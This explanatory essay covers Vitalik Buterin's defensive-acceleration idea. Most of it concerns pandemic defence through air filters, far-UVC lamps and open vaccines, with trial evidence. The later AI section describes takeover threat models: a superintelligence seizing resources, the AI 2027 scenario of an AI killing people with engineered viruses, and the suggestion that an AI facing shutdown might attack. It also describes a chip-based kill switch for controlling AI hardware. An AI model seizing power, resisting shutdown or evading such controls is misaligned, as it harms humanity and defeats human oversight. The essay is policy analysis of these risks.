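# Pandemic defense as Vitalik Buterin's model for defensive acceleration in AI

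## What is defensive acceleration, and what do pandemics have to do with it?

Defensive acceleration, usually written d/acc, is the view that society should speed up technology that protects people more than it helps attackers, so long as that technology does not concentrate power. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced the term in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), where the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. He applied the idea to war, computer security, misinformation and, with more difficulty, AI. Some of his clearest examples come from pandemic defense, such as filters and ultraviolet lamps that clean indoor air, and vaccines that anyone can make and whose design anyone can check.

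### A quarrel about speed

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto" that praised markets as the engine of technological progress and attacked fear of new technology as an ideology of stagnation. A movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was gaining followers at the time and also wanted technological progress in general to go faster. In November the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, but backed down after employees threatened to quit en masse. Much of the public argument over the firing concerned whether OpenAI was rushing toward superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly all mental work.

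Roberts (2023), in the Fortune column *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, reasonably reads the essay as a reply to Andreessen that accepts much of his manifesto. Buterin points out that life expectancy kept rising through a century that included two world wars, thinks even a decade of delay does great harm, and calls US drug regulators far too cautious. He disagrees with the accelerationists about direction, arguing that profit-seeking alone will not lead people to build the technologies that are most needed. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap because decades of worry about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them. He also distrusts the e/acc enthusiasm for weapons, which makes sense only if one expects the strongest military power to be on the right side of most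 wars, now and in the future.

The OpenAI affair left him just as wary of the opposite camp. The company's nonprofit board existed to restrain it, but in his telling, a handful of unaccountable people acted on secret information and refused to explain themselves. Buterin complained that too many plans for a safe future involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power", and he wanted a way to deal with technological risk that doesn't require such a group.

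### Why easy defense matters

Buterin built on the idea of the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend, given the available technology. "Attack" here means anything people do against the interests of others that those others feel they must react to, so a scam counts as well as an invasion. A technology favors defense when it helps people protect themselves more than it helps anyone harm them.

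Easy defense saves lives and property, and spares people the time they would otherwise spend on conflict. Buterin thinks its political benefit gets less notice, and his main example is Switzerland. It leaves large powers to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and it has survived among stronger neighbors with the help of good political strategy and its mountains. Hills also sheltered the stateless peoples of Zomia, an upland region of Southeast Asia that the anthropologist James C. Scott described. The open Eurasian steppe, which is hard to defend, is the opposite case. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argued more bluntly that where defense is hard, the likely course is a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest. These are illustrations, and a proper test would also have to examine mountainous countries with brutal governments, which he does not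 do.

Buterin argues that communities without a strong central authority find it fairly easy to reward what they like but very hard to agree on what to punish. He saw this in Gitcoin Grants, a scheme in which small donations steer a pool of money toward public projects in the Ethereum world. At his suggestion, one round let donors pay to take money away from projects they thought harmful, and many participants hated it. Decisions about punishment therefore tend to fall to a central board, but defensive technology makes some of them unnecessary. If computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to pursue each hacker. If vaccines arrive quickly, governments have less reason to go after superspreaders, the people who infect unusually many others.

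Buterin sorts defensive technology into four domains, two physical and two digital. Large-scale physical defense includes resilient infrastructure such as Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected during the war. Small-scale physical defense is biological and includes air filtration. He divides digital defense by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense covers cases where they agree easily, such as theft from a digital wallet, and includes the security chips inside phones. Information defense covers cases where they agree less, such as misinformation. His example is Community Notes, the system on X that attaches corrections to posts when users from across the political spectrum approve them.

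In the 2025 essay, Buterin explained why he wants defense, decentralization and acceleration together by describing what goes wrong when each is missing. Decentralization and acceleration without defense leave everyone exposed, until someone poses as a protector and stays in power. Centrally controlled defense fails when the central authority is itself the danger. He cites the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that Covid spreads through the air, and the possibility that government-funded research caused the pandemic. Defense without acceleration gives up the benefits of growth and rewards whoever cheats.

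### An older idea with a new condition

Buterin tells effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, that d/acc is a rebranding of their idea of differential technology development, with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. Nielsen (2024) traces the older term to *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that bans are weak because somebody will probably build any technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence the speed and order in which technologies arrive. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of others. His biological example closely resembles d/acc. He wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral and antibacterial drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological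 weapons for as long as possible.

Bostrom and Buterin differ over whom to trust. Bostrom thought surveillance technology was worth pursuing vigorously because it helps governments enforce rules, and that advances useful to both attackers and defenders were good when responsible countries made them. Buterin wants tools that keep people safe without anyone having to assume that the good side is in charge.

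The Oxford paper that Buterin cites turned Bostrom's proposal into advice for funders and regulators. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) suggest that it may be worthwhile to delay or halt technologies that raise risk and to advance "defensive, safety, or substitute technologies" ahead of them. Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper, explains these categories with familiar examples in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter based partly on it. A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does to a power plant. A defensive technology leaves the risk in place but limits the damage, as seat belts do. A substitute provides the same benefit with less danger, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuels.

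According to Sandbrink and colleagues, this approach can work only if people can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. They find that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg thinks the approach is most likely to succeed when the protective technology acts directly on the problem, people can judge the result without much dispute, and engineers can improve something that already exists. He adds that one willing funder is enough to start a protective technology, just as one reckless developer is enough to introduce a harmful one.

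### Clean air and fast vaccines

Buterin became that kind of funder by accident. In 2021 he received a large gift of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency. He destroyed 90% of them, then worth more than $6 billion, and sent the rest to CryptoRelief, a fund for Covid relief in India, according to The Defiant's *Vitalik and CryptoRelief Mobilize $100M To Combat Future Pandemics*. In a 2024 podcast interview, he told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that he had expected the donated coins to sell for $25 million at most, but they sold for about $470 million. CryptoRelief sent $100 million of that back to him, and he used it to co-found Balvi, a fund for riskier projects worldwide. A forum post, *Vitalik creates USD100M org to fund covid science and relief*, reproduces his announcement.

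Balvi pays for research on far-UVC, ultraviolet light at about 222 nanometers that inactivates airborne pathogens and that scientists are studying for use in occupied rooms. It also funds vaccines, rapid diagnostic tests, better masks, cheap air testers, studies of Long Covid, and air filtering in India, Sri Lanka and the United States. Other funding goes to software that searches public data for early signs of epidemics. Maryland Today's *Record-Breaking $9.4M Crypto Gift to Fund Study of Air Disinfection* reports a $9.4 million grant to the University of Maryland, and BestColleges' *Ethereum Founder Donates $15M in Cryptocurrency to UC San Diego* describes a $15 million grant for an institute on airborne disease.

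Buterin writes that Balvi requires every project it funds to be open source. CryptoRelief asked only for as much openness as was viable. Both rules bring decentralization into biology, because outsiders can check an open design and a factory in another country can copy it.

Buterin expects the need for pandemic defense to grow. Airborne viruses can reach more people in denser cities, and more air travel carries them further. Factory farms breed new strains of influenza, and measles probably came from a cattle virus less than 3,000 years ago. Bioengineering also keeps getting easier. By 2023 a person could design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory for synthesis and have the result within five days. Someone who releases an engineered virus, unlike someone who launches a nuclear missile, may never be identified. Buterin doesn't develop this last point, but it strengthens his case because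 threats of retaliation deter only people who expect to get caught.

Buterin's model for the response is the 19th-century water engineering that defeated cholera. When he announced the $100 million, he said clean air can do the same to airborne disease. The approach is attractive because people with safe tap water avoid cholera without having to make a decision or follow an official's order. He told 80,000 Hours that many of the measures he has in mind need "zero authoritarianism" and perhaps $5 billion of government money at most.

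Ransohoff, Petty and Sok (2026) have since used the comparison in *Ending respiratory infections* to launch Intercept, a $500 million philanthropic initiative for air cleaning and for preventives that each work against many viruses. They credit medicines as well as waterworks for the victory over cholera and typhoid, and warn that respiratory viruses come in hundreds of distinct, mutating strains. That variety favors cleaning the air, since a filter does not have to match the strain. The history is a slightly awkward fit for decentralization, though, because city governments built many of the great waterworks using taxes and legal powers.

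Cleaner air may only slow an outbreak, so Buterin also wants new pathogens to be detected automatically. Within a month of detection, a targeted vaccine or other preventive would be available to people around the world. The first Covid vaccines took about a year, which he considers a triumph. Local manufacturers would make the new preventives from open, verifiable designs, and people could take them themselves with a nasal spray or nebulizer.

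In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin applied the scheme to a "super plague" that kills 45% of the people it infects and has an R0 of 18. R0 is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Buterin suggested that if filters or ultraviolet light cut the time a typical particle stays in a room's air from an hour to a minute, R0 might drop to nine or less "just passively". That was a guess, and an R0 of nine would still be catastrophic. But the third round of infections from a single case would number 729 people instead of 5,832, which would leave more time for a vaccine to arrive.

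### What makes disease a clean example

D/acc is easier to apply to pandemics than to war or misinformation, for reasons Buterin only partly explains. One reason he often gives is that protection can be passive, as with an air filter, which works whether or not the people in the room know it is there.

The lack of a human enemy is closer to an inference. Buterin mentions in parentheses that defense sometimes means defense against nature, and he sorts the digital domains by how easily people agree on who the attacker is. He does not apply that test to biology, but people would readily agree that a virus is the attacker, since nobody sides with it and no fellow citizen loses when it is stopped. The fit is imperfect because people make engineered plagues, and during Covid governments aimed their restrictions at people who might be carrying the virus.

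Readers also have to infer that one person's protection helps others, though this follows from what Buterin told 80,000 Hours about how Covid spreads. Someone who avoids infection cannot pass it on, and a filter that one person buys cleans the air for everybody in the room. Military defenses often don't help others in this way. For example, a good missile shield lets a country attack its neighbors more safely.

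### A pandemic in 2042

In January 2025 Buterin described the whole scheme through a story set in 2042. Wastewater monitoring and open analysis of social media have already stopped two potential pandemics. When another virus appears, people betting on prediction markets put the chance of at least 10,000 cases at 60%. A day after scientists sequence the virus, owners of pocket air testers can download an update that detects it. Instructions for a vaccine that any modern medical facility could make are expected within weeks. Most people do nothing and rely on filtered, ventilated air. The outbreak is over two months later, though simulations suggest the disease could have been five times worse than Covid.

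The pandemic in Buterin's story ends partly because people take old-fashioned precautions. About 60% of them put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when they test positive. Buterin credits this behavior and heavy air filtering, not the vaccine, with pushing the reproduction number below 1. The precautions are voluntary, in keeping with the spirit of d/acc, but they mean the defense is no longer fully passive.

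His 60% also limits how contagious a virus such a society could handle. Suppose masks and isolation work perfectly for those who use them, so that six in ten infected people infect nobody and six in ten healthy people catch nothing. If people mix at random, transmission falls to 16% of its previous level. That would end an outbreak in which each case infected six others in filtered air, but not the super plague, in which each case infected nine. Each super plague case would still infect about 1.4 people, so ending the outbreak would also require the vaccine.

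## Do air filtration, far-UVC and open-source vaccines favor defense?

In his 2042 story, Buterin assumes that air filters and far-UVC lamps slow the spread of disease. Researchers have shown that both can clear most germs from a room's air. They have had more trouble showing that this makes the people in the room fall ill less often, because people also infect each other by touch, at close range and in other buildings.

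### Filtered air

A portable purifier's fan pushes air through a dense mat of fibers, usually a high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter, which traps the particles that carry viruses and bacteria. Engineers measure its effect in air changes per hour, the volume of clean air it supplies in an hour divided by the room's volume. A purifier that supplies 400 cubic meters an hour to a 50-cubic-meter bedroom provides eight air changes per hour. Clean air mixes with dirty air as it arrives, so one air change removes about 63% of the germs.

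If an infected person keeps breathing out germs, the concentration of germs in a well-mixed room settles at C = E / (V × λ). Here E is the number of germs the person emits per hour, V is the room's volume and λ is the number of air changes per hour from all sources, including open windows. Doubling λ halves the concentration. The same purifier therefore lowers the concentration more in a stuffy room than in a well-ventilated one.

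This arithmetic helps explain a disappointing result from American schools. Sun, Haghnazari and colleagues (2025), in *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools*, analyzed air from 200 classrooms, each given either four HEPA purifiers or four identical machines without filters. A typical classroom already had 3.3 air changes per hour. At their rated output, the purifiers added about 2.9, which should cut airborne germs by a little under half. The estimated odds of a heavy viral load fell by half, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 92% fall to more than a tripling. The number of different viruses in the air fell by about a third.

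Trials that tracked absence from school have had mixed results. *The Effect of Air Purifiers in Schools* (Bonan et al., 2025) found that purifiers in Milan lowered fine-particle pollution by 32% and absence by 12.5%. Milan's air is dirty, so part of the drop in absence may have come from less pollution rather than fewer infections. *The Efficacy of Portable Air Filters in Classrooms on Indoor Air Quality* (2026), a randomized trial in Nebraska, found no measurable benefit to attendance or grades. *Air Cleaners and Respiratory Infections in Schools* found that purifiers in two Swiss classes removed 77% of airborne particles. Absences for respiratory infections fell from 22 to 13, but the study had only 38 students, so the drop could be due to chance. Viruses were found in the students' saliva about as often with the purifiers as without.

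*Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools* (Erriu, Hasselgard-Rowe and colleagues, 2026) reviews 62 publications and reaches a more favorable conclusion. But only five were intervention studies, and more than half relied at least partly on mathematical models. The reviewers note that models tended to give larger effects because they assume ideal conditions.

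Care homes should be a good place to find a benefit from air filters, since residents are frail and spend most of their time indoors. In *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 91 English homes to receive filters or carry on as usual. Residents with filters in their bedrooms and shared rooms caught an average of 0.99 respiratory infections per winter, against 1.04 in the other homes. After adjustment the rate was 8% lower, with a confidence interval from 36% lower to 33% higher. This range includes a modest benefit but excludes a large one.

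The airflow was weak, though. Bedroom filters ran on their quietest setting and supplied 60 cubic meters of air an hour, or 1.2 air changes an hour in a 50-cubic-meter room. Hay and colleagues doubt that residents would have accepted the noise and cold draft of stronger machines.

An Australian trial used much stronger airflow. Thottiyil Sultanmuhammed Abdul Khadar, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Air Purifiers and Acute Respiratory Infections in Residential Aged Care*, gave 135 residents a purifier that provided at least eight air changes per hour, or three in night mode. Each resident was due to spend one phase with a real filter and another with a sham. About 25% caught an infection with the real filter and 34% with the sham. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but just reached it among the 104 residents who completed both phases. The shared rooms had no purifiers,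 so neither trial tested strong airflow throughout a building.

Filters are easy to buy but far from universal. Only five of the 91 English homes had any before the trial.

### Light that stops at the skin

Scientists first showed in the 1940s that ultraviolet lamps can disinfect air. Conventional lamps emit light at about 254 nanometers, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts, so installers aim them at the space above people's heads. Far-UVC lamps emit a shorter wavelength and can shine on the whole room. As Welch, Buonanno and colleagues (2018) explain in *Far-UVC light*, biological material absorbs this light so strongly that it cannot get through the dead outer layer of the skin or the surface of the eye, but it can pass into viruses and bacteria because they are so small.

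In *Far-UVC light (222 nm) efficiently and safely inactivates airborne human coronaviruses*, Buonanno, Welch and colleagues (2020) report inactivating 99.9% of two airborne coronaviruses in the laboratory with far-UVC doses of 1.2 to 1.7 millijoules per square centimeter. That is less than a tenth of the 23 millijoules per square centimeter that international guidelines allow a person per day, and US limits are higher.

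Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues (2022), in *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, tested far-UVC lamps in a full-sized room while continuously spraying bacteria into it. The lamps inactivated more than 98% of the microbes, equivalent to 184 air changes per hour. According to Columbia University's *New Type of Ultraviolet Light Makes Indoor Air as Safe as Outdoors*, other methods achieve the equivalent of five to 20 air changes per hour at best in practice in occupied rooms.

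*222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024) reports the first measurement of far-UVC's effect on airborne virus in a room where people were working. The room was in a Columbia animal facility, where staff release murine norovirus, which is harmless to humans, whenever they empty dirty mouse cages. The researchers switched four ceiling lamps on and off in alternate weeks over four months. With the lamps on, infectious virus in the air fell by 99.8%, or 412-fold. The room already had 36 air changes per hour, so by a simple calculation the lamps added the equivalent of 411 times that, or about 14,800. The researchers think that figure is too high because air in the room mixed poorly. Their corrected estimates are about 1,500 and 3,000, which are still far higher than bench tests would predict for the measured light levels.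 They have not settled why, so it is more certain that the lamps reduced airborne virus than by how much.

Evidence on human illness is much weaker. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 Danish care homes for six months. One home had lamps in its common rooms, another had them in common rooms and bedrooms, and ten had none. After adjustment for age, hospital-treated infections were 88% lower in the home with fewer lamps but only 31% lower in the home with more, and the second difference could easily have been chance. If the lamps were responsible, the home with more of them should have had at least as large a reduction.

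Other differences between the homes could account for the pattern. The researchers did not assign homes at random, and the home with the best result cleaned its common rooms every day, which most of the others did not. The count also included urinary infections, which often come from a resident's own bacteria. One of the researchers works for the company that made the lamps. The team calls the results preliminary and wants a randomized trial.

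One trial of far-UVC lamps is under way in Nova Scotia care homes. Its protocol, *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, assigns sections of the homes to far-UVC lamps or identical-looking lamps that give only visible light, and compares infections over three years. In February, PreMiEr (2026), a research center that studies microbes in buildings, announced a second trial, which will measure drug-resistant germs in the air and on surfaces in two Bolivian hospitals. That trial may show that the lamps make a hospital cleaner without showing that patients stay healthier.

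A trial of conventional UV lamps, an older technology than far-UVC, gives some reason for caution. ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long-Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025) summarizes the trial, in which the lamps shone toward the ceilings of shared rooms. Each section of a home had 3.81 respiratory infections per six-week cycle with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off, which was not a significant difference. Far-UVC may do better because it also treats the air between people, but it will not protect a resident who catches an infection in an untreated bedroom.

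Ozone is the main open safety question besides long-term exposure. *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter* (Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes how ultraviolet light can set off reactions that form ozone, a lung irritant that can then produce fine particles. The Columbia team saw no rise in ozone, but did not expect one because the room had 36 air changes per hour. In the Danish team's first measurements, ozone was too low for the monitor to detect, and the team has since started a more thorough study. Ventilation removes ozone, so it needs the closest monitoring in poorly ventilated rooms, which are also the rooms that most need the lamps.

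Far-UVC is still a technology for trials and early adopters in late 2026. Even upper-room UV, the established method, is new to many hospitals. In October, CHAIR (2026), a Canadian coalition against healthcare-acquired infections, announced pilots in Winnipeg and British Columbia but had only letters of intent for them.

Air filters and far-UVC lamps are of little use to an attacker. Someone planning to release a virus could use a filter to protect themselves, but they can already buy one, and installing filters in public buildings reduces the harm they could do.

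### Vaccines from a published recipe

Open-source vaccines have less evidence behind them. Buterin's 2023 essay names two projects that Balvi has funded, RaDVaC and PopVax, but gives no trial results for either. RaDVaC is a group of scientists who published instructions in 2020 for a Covid vaccine that people could mix and spray into their own noses. Members took it themselves, which might reveal an obvious side effect but, without a comparison group, cannot show whether the vaccine prevents disease. PopVax is an Indian company developing mRNA vaccines, which give cells temporary instructions to make a harmless piece of a pathogen so that the immune system learns to recognize it. US government scientists selected its Covid candidate for an early-stage trial, which tests safety and immune response in a small group. Neither project has brought a licensed vaccine to market.

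Publishing a design removes only some of the delay. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but testing and production took most of the following year. An open recipe lets a factory in another country start sooner and outsiders look for mistakes. The factory still needs equipment, pure ingredients and trained staff, and someone has to run the trials. Buterin's one-month goal is plausible only if regulators have already accepted the general method and need to check little more than the changes made for the new virus.

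Vaccine technology is also easier to misuse than a filter, because some methods involve modifying and growing viruses, and those skills overlap with the ones a weapon maker would want. Developers can reduce this risk by using methods such as mRNA, which don't require growing a virus, and by publishing how to make a finished vaccine while withholding risky research on the pathogen. But withholding research means not everything is open, so Balvi's open-source rule fits air filters better than it fits all of vaccine research.

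### Could all this stop measles?

Buterin estimated the combined effect of several defenses in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), an essay disputing a scenario in which an AI kills humanity with engineered diseases. He suggested that better air might cut transmission fourfold, that people might spread disease a third as much if they learned at once that they were infected, and that boosting the immune defenses of the airways might cut transmission by another factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold. In a population with no immunity, each measles case infects about 12 to 18 others (its R0). An 18-fold cut would lower that to between 0.7 and 1.0, and the disease would stop growing. Because measles already has an excellent vaccine, the estimate matters more for a new disease that spreads as easily.

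The multiplication assumes that every measure affects all transmission. If each instead affected half, independently of the others, better air would leave half of transmission untouched and cut the other half to a quarter of its original level, so 62.5% would remain. The same calculation gives 66.7% for testing and 83.3% for immune enhancement. Together, the three measures would leave about 35% of transmission, a 2.9-fold reduction. The table applies this illustrative calculation to a disease with an R0 of 15.

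| Share of transmission each measure reaches | Combined cut | People each case infects |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 times | 0.8 |
| 90% | 11 times | 1.4 |
| 75% | 6.1 times | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.9 times | 5.2 |

Stopping the disease would take about 97% coverage. Real coverage would probably be clustered, because a rich school that buys filters is more likely to buy tests as well. If all three measures reached the same half of transmission, together they would cut it only 1.9-fold, and each case would still infect about eight people. For a less contagious disease with an R0 of 2.5, close to early estimates for Covid, it would be enough for each measure to cover half of transmission independently of the others.

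Cleaning air well enough to dilute germs fourfold is physically possible, but expecting a fourfold cut in transmission is optimistic. In the typical classroom that Sun and colleagues studied, fourfold dilution would take about 14 of their purifiers instead of four. Far-UVC could achieve it easily if the results from test rooms carry over to real ones. But air cleaning can't cut total transmission fourfold unless at least three-quarters of it passes through treated air, and infections caught by touch, at close range or at home without a filter don't count toward that share. The English trial found no evidence of an effect this large at the airflow it used, with a best estimate of an 8% reduction in infections. Infections per resident aren't a direct measure of transmission, since visitors and staff keep bringing in new cases, but 8% is far below the 75% reduction that a fourfold cut requires.

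A threefold reduction from testing requires preventing two-thirds of transmission. In Buterin's 2042 story, about 60% of people stay home after a positive test. Even with instant tests and perfect isolation, that would reduce transmission only by a factor of 2.5, and the reduction would be smaller because some people infect others before they test positive. The factor of 1.5 for immune enhancement depends on treatments that Buterin describes as still under development.

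Buterin says these numbers are rough and far from the theoretical limit, and he agrees that many of the measures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly today. Much more capable AI might speed up deployment. For now, the evidence suggests that clean air could slow many outbreaks and end some of the milder ones, but stopping a disease like measles would still require a vaccine or restrictions on contact.

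### Who pays for clean air

The buyer of a filter pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit. Hay and colleagues estimate that 15 filters cost a care home about £10,275 over five years, including electricity and replacements. If the filters did prevent serious infections, much of the saving would go to the health service and to families, so a home that considered only its own budget would buy too few.

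Schools have the same problem in a milder form. The Brown University Pandemic Center cites an estimate for a school district that increases its supply of fresh air from 4 to 9.4 liters per second per person. The district would spend another $7.3 million on energy but gain $66 million in funding tied to attendance, and families would save $160 million. On those figures, the district would gain more than it spends even without counting the families' savings, so shared benefits alone cannot explain why classrooms remain stuffy. Administrators may reasonably doubt the forecast, since purifiers in Nebraska did not improve attendance. A district whose funding does not depend on attendance would also see little of the money.

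Governments and donors now cover some of the difference. SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026) puts US federal spending on new technology for clean indoor air at $150 million. That is 3% of the $5 billion in government funding Buterin thought his wider set of measures might need. The $500 million Intercept initiative is larger, though it also pays for preventive drugs.

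Trials may be the best use of such money at this stage. A good trial benefits every building owner, including those who paid nothing toward it, but a lamp maker has little reason to fund one that might show its product does not work. Trials also cost less than widespread installation. Research Nova Scotia (2023) added $1.1 million to test far-UVC in care homes, while Hay and colleagues estimate that equipping every care home in England with filters could cost £154 million over five years.

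## How does Buterin extend the argument to AI?

Buterin first presented cleaner air and faster vaccines as worth paying for regardless of the danger from AI, writing in 2023 that d/acc applies well even if fears about AI turn out to be largely unfounded. By July 2025 he was counting on the same tools to help people survive an attack by a superintelligence.

### The gap in the 2023 essay

Buterin considers AI different from the printing press or the airplane because it is a new kind of mind that may overtake ours, as humans overtook monkeys. He argues that a superintelligence might seize the Earth's resources and get rid of humans whatever its goal was, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5–10% on average.

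Buterin wants more for humans than survival. When he asked people which future with superintelligence they would want to live in, they most often chose the world of Iain Banks's Culture novels, but he sees the humans there as pets, living comfortably while AIs called Minds run everything. He doubts that people could keep control of a superintelligent AI by giving it orders, since an adult who was the legal slave of an eight-year-old could probably talk the child into signing a release. He also fears that a small elite with AI surveillance and robot armies might hold power forever, because it would not need the soldiers and officials that dictators have always relied on, some of whom refuse orders.

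After setting out his four domains of defense, Buterin admits that the program "does not yet address the big elephant in the room", superintelligent AI. Many people who worry about AI would give control of it to one authority, such as a multinational consortium. Buterin doubted that the public would trust any such body, so he ran polls asking whether people would rather see one group monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see everyone wait ten years. He polled three audiences about each of three possible monopolists (a company, a government and a multinational body). Majorities chose the delay in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven.

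Each poll was small, and people who follow Buterin online probably distrust central authority more than most. The question also had no option for letting everyone go ahead. The results are better evidence that his audience dislikes monopoly than that it wants a delay. Buterin took them as a warning to regulators whose licensing schemes would leave AI to a few companies. He wondered whether a ban on the most advanced research, perhaps with an exception for medicine, might be more popular if governments also required all research still allowed to be open source.

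Buterin was nearly as doubtful about the opposite plan, in which many companies build AIs and none grows much stronger than the rest. Ethereum's supporters try to stop any one program from running more than half of the network. The leading program's share fell from above 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked at it. With superintelligence, he feared, the strongest AI could improve itself and pull so far ahead that nobody would be strong enough to restore the balance.

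Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. For a simple illustration, suppose an AI's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its capability x, so that dx/dt = kx², and one AI starts 10% ahead of another. The leader is twice as capable as its rival by the time it has grown tenfold, and 11 times as capable by the time it has grown a hundredfold.

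Buterin preferred AI that extends human thinking. An early example is an image editor in which the artist and the AI take turns improving a picture, unlike a generator that makes the whole picture from one instruction. He did not think such tools could keep up for long with a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, so he looked to brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine and could shorten each exchange from seconds to milliseconds. Later, people might improve their brains biologically or upload their minds. Constant human input would also leave less of the planning to the AI, giving it fewer chances to act against human values.

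These interfaces require surgery, trials and regulatory approval, while a software company can release a new model as soon as it is ready. Buterin's plan needed time, and in 2023 he had no definite proposal for how to get it.

### Lawsuits and an off switch

Critics in the AI safety field made much the same point, and in January 2025 Buterin called their argument the most compelling one against his essay. They said people could build all the protective technology he wanted if they had fifty years, but human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. They concluded that governments would have to slow the dangerous work as well as speed up the good, even if this upset powerful people. Buterin conceded that he had offered little beyond vague appeals not to build risky superintelligence. He then asked which rules he would support if the danger was high and superintelligence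 might be five years away.

Buterin worried that AI rules go out of date. SB 1047, a failed California bill, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also thought militaries were the most likely to cause a catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their militaries from safety laws.

He first proposed legal liability, which would let people sue over harm done with AI. He would start with users, because they decide what the AI does. Users would then want AI that follows their intentions closely, which would give developers a reason to supply it. Since many users could never pay for a catastrophe, he would extend liability to the companies that offer AI as a service and the developers that build it. He suggests a kind of tax on control, under which a company that keeps control of its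 AI must use part of that control, perhaps 20%, for public purposes.

Buterin would extend liability to the owners and operators of any equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. For example, if an AI hacked a company's DNA synthesizers and made a virus with them, the victims could sue the company. Every laboratory, data center and power company would then have a reason to secure its machines. The rule fits d/acc because it would spread defensive technology without a central planner.

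Lawsuits are least effective at deterring the largest disasters. A company can lose no more than everything it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit hardly grows once the expected damage exceeds the company's assets, and no one could sue after human extinction. Buterin acknowledges that liability also doesn't constrain militaries and others who are above the law.

If Buterin became convinced that liability was too weak, he would add a soft pause, meaning the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year of emergency effort could easily achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work.

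In the most advanced version of Buterin's proposal, manufacturers would build a secure chip into all industrial AI hardware. Every week, three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, would each issue a cryptographic signature, a code that only that body can produce but any device can check. The hardware would keep running only if it received all three. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies could not shut down one country's data centers while sparing another's, or exempt an army. Laptops and phones would not have the chip, so they would keep running during a shutdown. Buterin accepts this because the alternative is to put a kill switch in people's personal devices.

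The hardware needs all three signatures, so any one body could stop the world's AI industry by refusing to sign. That makes a pause easy to start but gives each body great bargaining power. Buterin objects to plans that hand extreme power to a few people, and this one comes close, though the bodies could only stop the machines, not direct them. The chips would have to be in place long before the crisis, and a military that made its own hardware could leave them out. Buterin would rely on random inspections to catch this.

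Buterin calls liability and the soft pause stopgaps because he expects a laptop to be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today. People would need to use the time these measures gain to build defenses. He chose these defenses by asking how an AI might take over the world. It could hack computers, release a super plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other. Three of his four domains of defense directly address these threats.

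### AI on both sides

Buterin developed this idea in July 2025 in *My response to AI 2027*. AI 2027 is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published that April. In one of its endings, the United States races China and neglects safety, and an AI called Consensus-1 ends up controlling the world. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly through major cities. Once they have infected almost everyone, it triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones kill most of the survivors.

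Most critics of the scenario disputed its speed. Buterin also expects slower progress, but he objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though medicine cures cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

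Buterin hoped that combined measures would cut transmission roughly 18-fold, and he also wants devices that continuously read the genetic material in the environment. Standard PCR tests find only sequences that scientists already know, but these devices could also detect new ones. A virus could then no longer infect most of the world unnoticed, even if it caused no symptoms at first. He admits that these measures do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, but he doubts that either could give the AI such a sudden, complete victory.

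Buterin expects a biological war with an AI to harm people, but he thinks a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI from starting one, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose. This lowers the standard for defenses, which only have to make an attack a bad gamble. But the AI must also expect to do reasonably well without attacking. If it thought people were about to shut it down, it might accept poor odds.

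For these defenses to protect more than a small community of enthusiasts, Buterin says, three conditions must hold:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and they are not all puppets of Consensus-1.
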